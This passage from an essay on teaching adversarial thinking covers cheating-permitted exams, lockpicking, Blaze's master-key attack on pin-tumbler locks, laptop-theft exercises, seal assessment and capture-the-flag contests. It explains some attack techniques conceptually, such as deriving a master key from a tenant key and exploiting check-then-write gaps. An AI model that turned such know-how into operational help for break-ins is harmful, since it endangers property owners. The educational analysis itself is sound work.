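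The perfect success rate is weak evidence that the methods were good, because the teachers admit that they did not try very hard to catch anyone. They walked among the desks mainly to put students under pressure. Most of the methods did not need to be clever, and a slip of paper under the keyboard earned the same pass as the false book cover. Another of Schneier's readers observed that people who must carry out an attack will favour whatever works with the least effort, while people who merely enjoy such puzzles may overestimate how often an attacker needs something elaborate. The prize for creativity, however, encouraged methods that are fun to describe.

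Afterwards the class discussed what everyone had done and what else they might have tried. One student proposed leaving answer sheets in the printer tray, from which the teachers often took spare paper, and then asking for a sheet. The teachers would have assumed the paper was blank and handed him the answers. Others suggested going to the toilet. Conti and Caroland realised that they would have allowed it, even though they knew everyone was trying to cheat.

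Conti and Caroland drew five lessons about how adversaries behave. Adversaries exploit their surroundings, such as monitors that hide a desk from view. They exploit trust, and they take advantage of people who are lazy or predictable. They use their own unusual skills, as the student who wrote Chinese did, and they prepare a backup plan. The discussion may have taught students more than the exam did, because each had tried only one or two methods but could now hear about all of them. Votipka and colleagues found that hackers also learn from reading and hearing about other people's discoveries.

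### Sixty digits under strict rules

A team at the University of Birmingham adapted the idea for a third-year course on the security of real systems. *Teaching Adversarial Thinking by Having Students Circumvent Exam Rules* (Bowden, Chothia and colleagues, 2024) describes a mock exam in which students had 40 minutes to write the first 60 digits of pi. Students were told the question, the room and the full rules two weeks in advance. The teachers promised to enforce the rules to the letter and said that no others applied. They had deliberately written gaps into the rules in four ways.

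| How the teachers made the gap | Example of a rule | What a student could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that is too specific | People in the exam room may not talk to others in the exam room, except invigilators | Talk to someone outside, who reads out the digits |
| Wording that is too vague | Students may not "pass" anything to each other | Show notes to a neighbour, or leave them for someone to pick up |
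| Leaving something out | No laptops, tablets, smartphones or smart watches, and no use of Wi-Fi or Bluetooth | Bring a desktop computer or a server, or use a radio |
| Adding something unnecessary | Students must stay in their seats "once seated" | Avoid sitting down, and walk around the room |

All 86 students passed. Of the 64 who later described their final method, 48 had used a loophole, 16 had relied on other students and 8 had broken a rule without being caught. Some methods belonged to more than one group. Students had to describe their method in the survey to win a prize, so those with dull methods may have been less likely to answer. Even if none of the other 22 used a loophole, the share of students who did would be 56 per cent instead of 75.

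One rule banned anything with writing or printing on it. Students came with the digits sewn into a jacket sleeve, painted as a mosaic, encoded in the colours of a bracelet, and baked onto a pie as shapes with different numbers of edges. One student brought a server, and another built a device that vibrated the digits in his pocket. A group flew a drone carrying a poster of the digits past the window, and someone had the digits read out repeatedly over the room's speakers. Six students memorised ten digits each and combined them during the exam. Nine of the 64 students copied or overheard somebody else's solution, and some of them had planned only to do that.

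The teachers' rules had loopholes, but they didn't foresee how students would exploit them. Encoding the digits had not seemed obvious to them, yet 24 of the 64 students did it. Before the exam, someone had also suggested answering with the words "the first 60 digits of pi". Bowden and colleagues accepted this as a valid reading of their question but banned it, because everyone could have used it without thinking any further. They also found sheets hidden around the room with 59 digits on them. The teachers had said they would remove any writing that encoded the first 60, so whoever hid the sheets had presumably stopped at 59 on purpose, but the invigilators threw them away anyway.

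### Breaking rules and reading them closely

Conti and Caroland asked students to break a rule without being seen. Bowden and colleagues asked students to study the rules and find something they did not forbid, and failed anyone an invigilator caught breaking one. These exercises reward different skills. A student who writes answers on a drink can needs to watch the proctor and judge when to cover them. A student who brings a pie can leave it on the desk, but first has to compare the rule's wording with what its author was trying to prevent.

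Close reading is more like attacking software. A computer carries out its instructions as written, whatever the programmer meant, just as the ant company mails ants to any address on the card. Bowden and colleagues draw the same comparison with attacks on communication protocols, in which the attacker follows the protocol's rules but exploits an oversight in its design. Conti and Caroland's exam is better preparation for systems that depend on people's attention, such as a reception desk or a guard's patrol.

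The two exams overlapped in practice. The student who turned in a sheet he had written beforehand exploited a gap in the procedure, since nobody had issued official paper. At Birmingham, eight students broke the rules outright, for example by printing the digits on a false back for an ID card. They still got their marks, because the rules punished only students an invigilator saw cheating.

Bowden and colleagues took the large number of loopholes as a sign that students had understood the point of the course. It might equally show that students respond to incentives, since loopholes, unlike cheating, were safe. The teachers had also announced that the aim was to find a way to exploit the rules, so students knew there was something to find. They wouldn't know that when reading an ordinary contract or a company's refund policy.

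Neither exam asked students to repair the system they had beaten, although the Birmingham teachers' experience shows what such an exercise could teach. When they inspected the room before the exam, they dealt with attacks one at a time, wiping the whiteboard and removing hidden sheets, as an ordinary paranoid would. For future runs they considered adding a question that students would not see beforehand. This would make every bracelet, pie and mosaic useless, whether or not the teachers had thought of it, because a student would have to get the question out of the room and an answer back in. The teachers would no longer have to recognise every way of writing down pi, but they would have to assume that nobody leaked the question. A student who could explain this trade-off would understand something about what Yudkowsky calls deep security.

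### Boundaries

A teacher who rewards cheating has to make clear when it is allowed. Conti and Caroland told students that they could cheat on this one exam but not on any other graded work. They had considered giving an exam that students could pass only by cheating, without telling them that cheating was allowed. They rejected the idea because it would put students in an unfair ethical dilemma and send the wrong message, and because most students would probably fail rather than cheat.

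Many students at Birmingham asked whether the teachers could report them to the academic integrity committee, so the rules stated that nobody would face a misconduct case and that the worst penalty was failing a test worth 2 per cent of the course mark. The invigilators were more lenient in practice, asking students who broke a rule to stop and letting them try another method.

The teachers allowed students to try to trick or persuade staff, and agreed in advance how invigilators should respond so that every student would be treated the same. Only one student tried this before the exam, in a message to a teaching assistant. The teachers did not allow anything that would disrupt the exam for others. When students talked online about setting off the fire alarm or bringing in large speakers, probably as a joke, the staff reminded them that national law still applied and there were other classes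 in the building.

Staff who promise to enforce rules literally also have to agree on what the rules mean. One teacher told a student he could bring a particular games console. On the day, the invigilators banned it because it could use Wi-Fi, although the written rule prohibited only the use of Wi-Fi, not devices capable of it.

Security reviews carry a different risk, because they concern products other people rely on. Kohno reserved the right to edit posts on the 2008 blog, for example if a student published a *zero-day exploit*, an attack on a flaw the maker has not yet had a chance to fix. The staff might remove the details first and then work with the student on a revised version.

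### The exams as practice

The pi exams met only some of the conditions that Ericsson and colleagues set out. Students worked hard at a task they could understand without specialist knowledge, and they found out at once whether their method had worked. But each class did the exam only once, and nobody chose the task to correct a particular student's weakness. The feedback also carried little information, because every student passed. A student who had analysed each rule for two weeks got the same result as one who copied the digits from a poster outside the window.

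At Birmingham, students did some of the practice before the exam. Thirty-six students described backup methods, so many had presumably looked for another gap after finding their first. When students asked whether something was allowed, the teachers usually referred them to the rules, because they wanted students to interpret the rules for themselves.

Neither team tested its students before and after the exercise. Bowden and colleagues report that most students enjoyed the exercise and understood its purpose, and Conti and Caroland asserted that such exercises provide lasting memories and teach students to evaluate a system. When Schneier publicised the exam in *Teaching the Security Mindset*, readers objected to the lack of testing. Alan Kaminsky, a computer science professor, complained that the article offered "not a shred of data" and proposed comparing 20 students who had taken the exam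 with 20 who had not, a year later, on how secure a system they could build. Another reader replied that almost any single lesson would fail such a test, and that a teacher who dropped every lesson that failed would have very little left to teach.

The reply is strong. With 20 students in each group, Kaminsky would have needed an effect of about 0.9 standard deviations to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. An effect that large would lift an average student above roughly four fifths of those without the training, which one afternoon is unlikely to do. A fairer test would take place within weeks and use a task closer to the exam, such as finding gaps in the rules of a library or a competition. If students did no better at that, there would be little reason to expect them to design safer software a year later.

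Some of Schneier's readers also suggested ways to turn a single exam into repeated practice. One suggested running it again and banning every method students had already used, so that they would have to look past the first idea that works. Another suggested having half the class invigilate while the other half cheated, then swapping roles a week later. The invigilators would learn within the hour what they had missed, much sooner than people defending real systems usually do.

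Bowden and colleagues planned to repeat their exam with a different question, partly because news of it had spread. Three of the six prospective students who answered a teaching assistant's question online had already heard about the exam from the year above, and some were discussing what they would do. The teachers also hoped to compare the complexity of students' solutions with their overall course marks. This would show whether good students devise elaborate cheats, but not whether devising them had made anyone better at security.

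## Exercises from physical security

A student trying to open a padlock knows she has succeeded as soon as the shackle moves, while a security review gives no such prompt feedback. She does not need to know how to program or how networks work. A teacher can also cut a lock open to show her the parts, whereas most of the processing of what she enters on a web page is hidden from her on another computer.

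A visible mechanism also makes it easier for beginners to name the assumption they are attacking. A padlock's designer assumes that only the right key will move every part into position, and beginners can see this happen without that key.

### Picking a lock

The pin-tumbler lock is the most common good-quality door lock in the United States. Its keyhole is in a cylinder, called the plug, that has to turn inside a fixed shell to open the lock. Springs push several stacks of small pins down from the shell into the plug, and the pins stop the plug from turning. Each stack has a break in it. The right key lifts every stack until its break lines up with the border between plug and shell, and then the plug can turn. If a key lifts even one stack too far, or not far enough, that stack still blocks the plug.

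To open a perfectly made lock without the key, someone would have to set every pin stack to the right height at the same time. Six stacks with seven possible heights each give 7⁶, or 117,649, combinations. But manufacturers cannot make every pin and hole identical, so some stacks resist more than others when someone tries to turn the plug. A picker can therefore set the stacks more or less one at a time, without searching for the whole combination. In *Cryptology and Physical Security* (2002), Matt Blaze, then a cryptographer at AT&T Labs, says these small imperfections make picking possible, though it takes finesse and skill and is much harder on better locks.

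The finesse in lockpicking is tacit knowledge. A picker judges through a thin strip of metal how hard a pin is pushing back, and nobody learns to do that from a description. One student may understand the lock completely and still fail to open it, while another may open it by jiggling the tool, with no idea why that worked. The student who understood the lock is still better prepared to question another mechanism.

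Conti and Caroland held a padlock lab early in their cyber warfare course. They wanted it to be fun, but mainly they wanted to challenge students' assumptions about physical security and show what locks and computer systems have in common for someone trying to defeat them. The course also included a case study of flaws in San Francisco's electronic parking meters and a video on "no-tech hacking", meaning attacks on people and the systems that depend on them. They did not report whether picking padlocks changed how students looked at software.

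A teacher could easily check what a student has learned from the lab by asking what the manufacturer would have to change to keep the student out. A student who has learned only the manual skill may ask for a stronger lock, while one who understands the mechanism might say that the parts should fit more closely, or that nobody should be able to tell that one pin is right until all of them are. Hiding partial success would also protect the device described earlier, which takes slightly longer to reject a password whose first character is correct.

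### A cryptographer reads about locks

Blaze came to locks from computers. In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, Blaze (2003) recalls wondering whether the methods of cryptology might help to analyse things that don't use computers. Locks seemed a natural place to start because people in computer security had borrowed so many metaphors from them. He read everything he could find about locks, and soon after learning the basics, he found a flaw in most master-keyed systems.

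In an office building with a master-key system, each tenant's key opens one door and the master key opens them all. Locksmiths usually arrange this by adding a second break to the pin stacks, so that they also release the plug when the master key lifts them. In Blaze's example, a lock has five stacks. The tenant's key lifts each of them to height 1, written 11111, and the master key is 44444. The locksmith intends only these two keys to open the door. But each stack blocks or releases the plug independently of the others, so any combination of 1s and 4s, such as 11114, will open it. There are 2⁵, or 32, of these keys in all, including the two intended ones.

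One of the first things cryptographers ask about a proposed cipher is whether an attacker can test one bit of the key independently of the rest. If so, they consider the cipher hopelessly insecure. Blaze asked the same question with "pin stack" in place of "key bit". A tenant already has a key that works, so she can learn about the master key one position at a time, from whether the door opens. For a lock with *P* stacks and *D* heights, the number of possibilities she has to try falls from

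*D*ᴾ to at most *P* × (*D* − 1).

With six stacks and seven heights, that is 36 tries instead of 117,649. Blaze compared the flaw to a famous one in Tenex, an early operating system, which let an attacker find a password one character at a time. With permission from the systems' managers, he tried the attack on ten systems in educational and commercial buildings, with locks from five manufacturers. It found the master key every time, usually within a few minutes.

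Better machining makes a lock harder to pick, but even a perfectly made lock would have this flaw. It comes from the false assumption that a person with the key to one door has no useful information about the others.

Blaze considered two kinds of repair. A locksmith can add a meaningless extra break to each stack, so that the tenant of a six-stack lock ends up with 2⁶, or 64, candidates for the master key instead of one. However, the extra breaks make the lock easier to pick and increase the chance that somebody else's key will open it. The owner could instead buy locks with a separate ring around the plug, which gives the master key its own border. All the stacks must then line up with the same border, so a mixture of the two keys won't open the lock and the tenant learns nothing from trying one. This is closer to what Yudkowsky calls deep security, because the owner no longer has to assume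 that tenants won't experiment. But a thief without any key can work out the master key more easily by taking such a lock apart.

Blaze's paper is a good example of a person applying the security mindset from one field to another, though he was an expert who went looking for the connection. *Master-Keyed Mechanical Locks Fall to Cryptographic Attack* (Robinson, 2003) reports that Blaze began by asking, in general terms, what cryptographic theory might offer, and only then thought of locks. Most of Gick and Holyoak's subjects needed a hint to make such a connection, and Blaze's question in effect served as his. He also remarked that computer security specialists are often surprisingly unsceptical about claims of physical security. If he is right, years of practice on computers do not by themselves make people suspicious of physical locks.

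Some readers were unimpressed. Robert Darlington (2003), in *Re: Master Key Copying Revealed*, wrote that the techniques were more than 100 years old and that every locksmith who had taken the trade association's master-keying course knew them. At a convention in Las Vegas that he attended as a locksmith, he and his colleagues had worked out the hotel's master key from four or five floor keys. His story seems to describe comparing several keys, which Blaze's paper lists as a known method, whereas Blaze's own attack needs only one. But Blaze had also found a 1987 message describing a very similar attack, and he accepted that people had probably discovered his attack several times.

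In a reply to *Keep it secret, stupid!*, Bram Cohen (2003), the creator of BitTorrent, asked why Blaze had not consulted any locksmiths before calling the attack new. He also asked how common the various ways of breaking into locks were in practice, which is a question about what Schoenmakers and colleagues call evaluating. A burglar who can break a window doesn't need a master key, but a dishonest employee who wants to leave no trace might.

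The dispute over who discovered the flaw first matters less to a teacher. A flaw that locksmiths have known for decades is still new to most students, and a teacher who knows the answer can tell students at once whether they have found it.

### Stealing laptops with permission

A thief can also get through a locked door by persuading somebody to open it. In 2008 Trajce Dimkov, then a doctoral student at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, asked the members of a security mailing list for ideas on how computer security students could practise this kind of attack. In *Pen testing for educational purposes*, he outlined an exercise in which master's students would get physical possession of a device such as a laptop and then extract encrypted data from it, scoring points at each checkpoint. The checkpoints would show a student whether she had failed at talking her way in or at the technical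 work that followed.

*Training students to steal* (Dimkov, Pieters and Hartel, 2011) describes the assignment that came out of this work. Dimkov and his colleagues worried that students who learn only the technical side of security will favour digital solutions and neglect the physical and social side. Dimkov's doctoral thesis, *Alignment of Organizational Security Policies* (2012), makes a related point about organisations. Locks and cameras, encryption, and trust between colleagues all protect the same information, but each needs a different kind of expert. A locksmith might approve an office door and a network engineer the encryption on the laptop behind it, while nobody checks whether the caretaker would open that door for a student who says she left her notes inside.

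Dimkov lent laptops to 30 randomly selected staff members on the pretext of a user survey, then asked students to steal them for course credit. According to *Stealing for science* (2012), a University of Twente press release on his doctoral research, the students succeeded in 30 of 60 attempts.

Students may have learned more from the failed attempts than from the successful ones. Nobody had failed the pi exams, but a student who came back without a laptop had a reason to work out which of her assumptions about the building or its staff had been wrong. The success rate is an imperfect guide to how often real thieves would succeed, because a student who was stopped could explain herself, while a thief might have to run.

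The exercise also involved deceiving people who had not signed up for the course. Dimkov, van Cleeff and colleagues (2010) warned in *Two methodologies for physical penetration testing using social engineering* that badly conducted tests of this kind can upset employees, violate their privacy, damage their trust in the organisation and lead to lawsuits. They proposed two ways of running a test, both meant to reduce the harm. In one, the person looking after the laptop knows about the test, and the students try to get past everyone else. In the other, that person doesn't know, which makes the test more realistic but harder on them.

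Lending staff laptops on a pretext is an exercise of the more realistic kind. Nobody lost their own computer, and the university's security staff knew about the tests beforehand, which reduced the risk that a student would be arrested or hurt. But a member of staff who agreed to take part in a survey as a favour, and then lost the laptop because she helped a student, might reasonably feel that the university had tricked her twice. Conti and Caroland's students, by contrast, deceived only teachers who had invited the deception.

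In *Laptop theft*, Dimkov, Pieters and Hartel compared the tests with records of laptops stolen from two universities. From both, they concluded that cameras and access control played a limited role and that employees' security awareness mattered most. A student who had tried to steal a laptop would have experienced this directly. Otherwise, she might have written a threat model that covered encryption and door locks but left out the people.

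However, the number of stolen laptops measures the university's defences and is very weak evidence of what students learned, since a student could succeed because a door happened to be open. To measure learning, the teachers could have asked students to list the ways into an unfamiliar building before and after the assignment. Someone who did not know which lists came first could then have counted the plausible routes that relied on people.

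Twente later tried the same idea in a different form. *Teaching Information Security students to "Think thief"* (Hartel and Junger, 2012) describes a course that asked students to take the viewpoint of a motivated offender instead of a security engineer. After teaching the course for three years, Hartel and Junger concluded in *Teaching Engineering students to "Think thief"* that thinking like a thief inspired students to design creative projects. This is the instructors' own judgement, and creative projects do not necessarily show that students will notice flaws elsewhere.

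*Teaching empirical social science research to cyber security students*, by Barth, Hartel and colleagues, describes a later version in which computer science students carried out experiments on human behaviour. Experiments can teach students to test why an attack works, which stealing a laptop does not. A student who gets past a receptionist while carrying a toolbox may conclude that the toolbox got her in. If she tries 20 receptions with the toolbox and 20 without, she may discover that most receptionists let everybody in. An attacker can use the method without knowing why it works, but a defender needs to know, because training receptionists to be suspicious of toolboxes would be a waste of time if they also let in people without them.

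Universities still let students attack them for credit, although the targets may now be computer systems. Leiden University (2026) plans to repeat a course in which students hack the university, and its policy is to work with anyone who reports a vulnerability. The course takes far more time than its two credits suggest, and students reportedly take it because they enjoy it. Their enthusiasm helps them practise, but it makes the results hard to generalise because people who would dislike the work presumably do not enrol.

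### Inventing attacks before judging them

Roger Johnston spent much of his career attacking security devices on behalf of the people who relied on them. He led the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later a team of the same name at Argonne National Laboratory. Both teams examined locks, tags, access-control devices and especially *tamper-indicating seals*, such as the numbered strips that close shipping containers.

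A seal is meant to show an inspector that somebody has opened a container, not to keep anyone out. To defeat it, an attacker has to open the container and then repair or replace the seal so well that nobody notices. This makes a seal a slightly harder exercise than a padlock. Students need someone to play the inspector, and they have to think about the inspector's habits, the record of serial numbers, and where the spare seals are kept.

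In papers and talks, Johnston recommended working in roughly this order:

1. Learn how the device works and how people really use it, which may differ from the instructions. Ask the junior staff who handle it every day.
2. Play with the device.
3. Invent as many attacks as possible, without anyone judging them.
4. Play with the device some more.
5. Sort the ideas, choose the most promising and partly develop them.
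6. Find out which attacks are feasible, and devise countermeasures.
7. Demonstrate the attacks, and test the countermeasures as well.

He wanted judgement to come late because an early objection can end a line of thought that would have led to a good idea. Suppose a student proposes dissolving the container with acid. The idea is useless, but it shifts attention from the seal to the rest of the container, and another student may then ask whether the doors would come off at the hinges with the seal intact. If the teacher explained right away what was wrong with acid, the class might go back to the seal.

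Research on brainstorming supports only part of this advice. In *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (1987), Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe found that people who brainstormed together produced fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone, apparently mainly because only one person in a group can speak at a time. A teacher could keep Johnston's rule against early criticism but have students write their own lists before talking to each other.

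Johnston preferred assessors who were independent of the device's maker, creative, sceptical and good with their hands. He looked for people who already enjoyed finding loopholes, including some whom an ordinary manager might regard as troublemakers. His advice on whom to choose resembles Kelsey's suspicion that the attacker's mindset is a talent, but it doesn't show that others couldn't learn it, since an employer who needs an assessment soon will sensibly choose people who can already do it.

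He thought that a device's designers made particularly poor assessors of it. A favorable assessment helps their careers, and they have spent months thinking about how to make the device work for an honest user. They also tend to concentrate on the feature they are proud of. The designer of a fingerprint reader may worry about copied fingerprints and forget the wire that carries the signal to open the door. Kelsey's experience suggests a limit to this advice, since the designers he questioned often had all the information needed to find the flaw. A team that excludes the designer loses the person who knows where that wire runs. It could interview her at the start and have others invent and judge the attacks.

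One of Johnston's maxims was that an assessment that finds no vulnerabilities is worthless and wrong. The general claim is impossible to refute, and it could encourage assessors to pad a report with trivial flaws. It is more useful in a classroom, because it stops students from giving up after ten minutes and declaring the device secure.

Johnston bases his recommendations on many years of defeating real devices. That record is good evidence that his teams could find flaws, but much weaker evidence that his procedure gave them the ability, since he also chose unusually suitable people. A teacher could test the procedure itself by giving ordinary students the same seal, having half of them follow his steps while the other half work as they like, and counting the attacks in each group that get past an inspector.

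In *Adversarial Safety Analysis* (2004), Johnston also argued that people looking for safety hazards could benefit from imagining a malicious adversary, even though most accidents have none. The programmer quoted earlier, who modelled chance failures as deliberate attacks, had the same idea. Imagining an adversary gives a designer who would never suspect her colleagues of sabotage a reason to ask what a saboteur would do, and a tired colleague might do some of the same things by mistake.

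Attacking seals also led Johnston to propose a different design, which he called *anti-evidence* seals. An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of tampering, such as a torn strip, until an inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to repair the damage or fit a counterfeit. With an anti-evidence seal, the owner stores a secret, such as a number, in the seal when closing the container, and the seal erases it at once if anybody opens it. The inspector then checks that the secret is still there. An attacker who never knew the secret cannot put it back. The owner still has to assume that nobody can read the secret before it is erased or get it from the inspector, but no longer has to assume that the inspector will recognise a good forgery.

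## Capture-the-flag contests and build-and-break assignments

In a *capture the flag* contest, the organisers plant a flaw in a program and hide a secret string, the flag, that players can reach only by exploiting the flaw. A player who submits the right string must have found a way in, so computer security teachers can tell that she succeeded without judging her work. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) traces these contests to DEF CON, a hacker conference, in the mid-1990s. People first valued them as a legal way to practise attack and defence, and universities and employers now use them for training and for testing skill.

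*Why You Should Start with the Offense* (Kranch, 2019) describes two main forms of capture-the-flag contest. A *jeopardy* contest consists of separate puzzles of increasing difficulty, sorted into categories such as cryptography and web exploitation. In an *attack-defence* contest, every team receives an identical computer running the same flawed services. Each team looks for the flaws, patches its own copy, and steals flags from teams that have not yet patched theirs. *CTF for education* (2026) also includes purely defensive contests and *wargames*, which people can play at any time and at their own pace.

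Puzzles of this kind come closer to deliberate practice than anything else in computer security. In the online exercise Microcorruption, for example, a player first reads a program's instructions to find a password the programmer left there. Next she works out the password from the way the program uses memory. Then she types more than the program has room for, so that the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. Later levels add protections against this trick. Each level suits someone who has just finished the one before, the program accepts or rejects each attempt at once, and she can try as often as she likes. Ericsson and Harwell would probably still call this purposeful rather than deliberate practice, because no teacher has picked the next puzzle to correct her particular weakness.

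### How well the exercises teach

Votipka, Zhang and Mazurek (2021), in *HackEd*, checked 31 popular online exercises against teaching principles from research on learning. They completed 313 challenges, and the organisers of 15 of the exercises commented on the results.

| Principle | Where exercises did well | Where they fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Build on what students know | 23 let students choose challenges to suit their experience, and 29 had challenges that built on earlier ones | Only 2 pointed out what earlier knowledge a challenge required |
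| Help students organise what they learn | 12 connected challenges with a story | 18 did not clearly group related challenges |
| Give practice and feedback | All had students exploit flaws, and 28 offered hints or answered questions | 19 gave no direct feedback except whether the flag was right, and only 5 had students write secure code |
| Encourage students to reflect on their learning | 30 taught how to use a technique | Only 6 explained when to use it elsewhere, and 5 explained why |
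| Provide a supportive setting | 18 had a forum or chat channel | Only 9 helped people find a team, and 5 used language that belittled beginners |

The reviewers recorded whether an exercise had each feature, not how good it was or what students learned from it. Still, the table limits the comparison with deliberate practice. Checking the flag shows for certain whether a player has succeeded but gives her very little other information, because a player who made one small error gets the same rejection as one who misunderstood the whole program. Ten exercises sometimes gave more help. In one challenge on the site Root-me.org, a player who changes the correct part of memory but puts the wrong value there is told she is on the right track. Organisers told the reviewers that writing such responses for every challenge was difficult.

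Beginners may suffer most from the lack of guidance. In *I'm trying to learn. . . and I'm shooting myself in the foot*, Mattei, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) watched 37 beginners try to exploit 51 flawed programs. They noted that beginners often become frustrated and quit despite plentiful online resources. Judging these exercises by the skill of the people who still play them will therefore overestimate how much they help a typical beginner.

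Players are less likely to transfer a technique to new problems because they get too little explanation of when and why it works. Votipka and colleagues give an example with three challenges. In the first, a player decodes a message in which every letter has been shifted by the same number of places, which she can do by trying all 25 shifts. In the second, she finds a hashed password by hashing every word in a dictionary. The third uses RSA, a cipher that is secure only if nobody can split a certain large number into its two prime factors, but the primes are too small. All three systems fail because the attacker has few enough possibilities to try them all. A player who notices this after two challenges has a better idea of how to start the third than one who has learned two unrelated tricks.

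Gick and Holyoak's subjects were more likely to transfer a solution after comparing two cases, so an exercise could ask players what the first two challenges have in common. The reviewers suggested simpler prompts, such as asking players to predict what an attack will do before they run it or to explain afterwards why it worked. Nine organisers had never considered helping players reflect in this way.

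These prompts would be even more useful where a language model can solve the puzzles. Students could already look up instructions for at least some of the challenges in 28 of the 31 exercises, and a capable model would also solve new challenges that nobody has written about. A teacher could then no longer infer from a flag that the student had practised anything, but could ask her in person to predict the effect of a changed attack. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes two challenges about corrupting the data from which a language model learns. Students at Carnegie Mellon University reported in a survey that the challenges interested them. The survey did not test whether students became better at finding flaws, or how their learning changes when a model solves the challenges for them.

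### Knowing that there is a flaw

The main limitation of capture the flag is that players know a flaw exists. They also know that the organisers expect somebody to find it in a reasonable time. Players can often tell from a puzzle's category what kind of flaw it is, so someone who opens one marked "web exploitation" does not have to consider whether the weakness lies in the encryption, the physical security or the staff.

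Organisers deliberately leave out the search for a target. The organisers of Google's contest told the *HackEd* reviewers that in real security testing this search depends mostly on luck or takes up most of a weekend, and that players enjoy solving the problem itself. Only nine of the 31 exercises had any challenge as complex as real software. A player may therefore solve hundreds of puzzles without ever deciding which of a company's systems to examine first.

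She also gets no practice in deciding when to stop. Suppose a professional reviewer thinks there is an even chance that a program has a serious flaw, and that each day of searching would reveal an existing flaw one time in five. If she finds nothing in five days, the chance that there is a flaw falls to

0.5 × 0.8⁵ ÷ (0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5),

or about 25 per cent, and she might do more good by moving to another program. For a player in a contest, the chance is still 100 per cent after five days, so she should keep going if she has the time. Persistence is a useful habit, but someone who has practised only on puzzles has had no reason to learn when it stops paying.

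A teacher could include some programs without a planted flaw and give credit for correctly reporting that there is nothing to find. Players would have to lose points for wrong reports, or they would claim that every difficult program was sound. The teacher would also have to be fairly sure that these programs were sound, which is much easier with 50 lines of code than with 50,000.

Attack-defence contests bring back some of these decisions. A team has limited time to examine several services and does not know how many flaws each contains. Kranch describes how a middling team might patch a service, move on, and later realise that other teams are still getting in through a flaw it missed. Even the best teams often fail to find every flaw. Teams still know that the organisers have planted flaws, but they have to judge when a service is safe enough to leave.

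### The reference-monitor assignment

*Teaching the Security Mindset With Reference Monitors* (Cappos and Weiss, 2014) describes an assignment in which students try to exploit accidental flaws in each other's programs. A *reference monitor* is code that stands between a program and the resources it uses, such as files, and checks every request against a rule. Students write a short one in Python, usually in a week, and then try to get past everyone else's.

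In one version, the monitor must stop a program from making "MZ" the first two characters of a file, which marked the file as executable in an old format. It must allow everything else, including "MX" at the start or "MZ" further on. It must also be fast, so it cannot reread the file before every write. Students start from an example monitor that blocks a single write of "MZ" at the start of the file. An attacker can defeat it by writing "Z" in the second position and then "M" in the first, because the monitor allows each of those writes.

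To prevent this, the monitor has to store what is in the first two positions. Students who add a memory often make new assumptions, which their classmates then exploit. The table lists the common assumptions, starting with the most often exploited.

| What the student assumes | How a classmate can make it false |
|---|---|
| The monitor's record always matches the file | Request a write that fails, such as one beyond the end of the file, which the monitor records as if it had succeeded |
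| Nothing changes between the check and the write | Send several requests at once, so that one alters the file after the monitor has checked another |
| One record is enough for every file | Open a second file, and so overwrite what the monitor remembers about the first |
| A file with the same name is the same file | Delete the file and create a new one under its old name |

Scripts run every attack against every monitor, so a teacher can mark a large class quickly. In a third part, which some schools leave out, each student receives an attack that beat her monitor. She has to repair the monitor and classify her mistake, which connects the failure to the assumption behind it.

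Classmates found a flaw in about 80 per cent of the monitors. Most teachers who have tried the assignment also made errors, including a majority of the academics who had one evening to do it at a summer workshop. Cappos and Weiss took this as a sign that the task requires people to question assumptions as well as know the material. But a lack of knowledge does explain some of the failures. Students at the Evergreen State College overlooked simultaneous requests partly because they had not yet taken the course that covers them.

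The paper's most prominent result is that 76 per cent of students who did not understand reference monitors beforehand learned the concept. This figure comes from one multiple-choice question on whether a program accesses the operating system directly, through the monitor, or by whichever route its programmer prefers. Of the 34 students whose answers before and after could be matched, 21 got it wrong at first, and 16 of those got it right later. With three options, some would have guessed correctly. If those who had not learned the answer guessed at random, about 13 or 14 of the 21 had learned it, or 64 per cent.

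Other teaching probably accounts for part of the improvement. The survey also asked about access control, which the assignment did not address, and five of the ten students who had missed that question later answered it correctly. Cappos and Weiss suggest that these students had learned from lectures and reading. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much the lectures also helped with the first question. None of the questions asked students to find a flaw, and Cappos and Weiss leave a direct test of the security mindset to future work.

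A teacher could use the assignment for such a test. Cappos and Weiss wrote another version, in which a program may write private data to a file but must never be able to read it back, and found it about equally difficult. The teacher could set one version early in a course and the other at the end, and have the same outside team attack both sets of monitors. If more of the later monitors survived, students would have become better at building defenses, which is harder to show than an improvement in quiz scores.

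Many attackers give a defender much of the feedback she would normally lack. In a class of 70, 69 other students attack each monitor. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding a particular flaw, all 69 would miss it only about 3 per cent of the time. But classmates have heard the same lectures and may overlook the same things, so if one misses a flaw, the others are more likely to miss it too.

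### Build It, Break It, Fix It

*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a contest designed to test whether people can build a secure system from the start, which existing security contests did not do. The contest has three phases of about two weeks each. Teams first write a program to a published specification, then look for flaws in other teams' programs, and finally repair their own. The researchers ran three contests in 2015, with 116 teams in total.

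One task was to write a program that keeps a secure log of who entered and left each room of an art gallery. An attacker who has the log file but not its password should be unable to read the entries or change them unnoticed. A team proves a breach of secrecy by stating what the log contains, and the contest's software checks the answer by querying the log with the correct password. To prove tampering, the team submits an altered log. The attack succeeds if the builders' program accepts the altered file and gives a wrong answer about who was in the gallery.

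A builder thus learns of a flaw through an attack she can run herself, which is hard to dismiss as opinion. The contest software also checks the attackers' submissions. In spring 2015, it rejected 15,314 of the 24,796 test cases submitted by 68 teams, or 62 per cent. Unlike the students who wrote Kohno's security reviews, a team could not get credit for a flaw that did not exist.

The scoring encourages teams to look beyond obvious flaws. Builders lose four times as many points for a security flaw as for an ordinary bug. Attackers gain the same number, split among all the teams that report the flaw, so a team that finds a flaw alone earns ten times as much as it would if ten teams had found it. Builders also earn points for speed and extra features, so they face the same temptation to neglect security that Anderson saw in commercial software.

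Teams that had also built a qualifying program were significantly more likely to find security flaws in other teams' programs. Building may have taught them where others would go wrong, but the researchers did not assign teams to build or not to build. By their counts, only 15 of the 108 attacking teams had not built a qualifying program, and those 15 may have been less able or less committed. The builders had also just spent two weeks on the same specification, so they might have had no advantage in attacking a different kind of program.

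### The mistakes builders made

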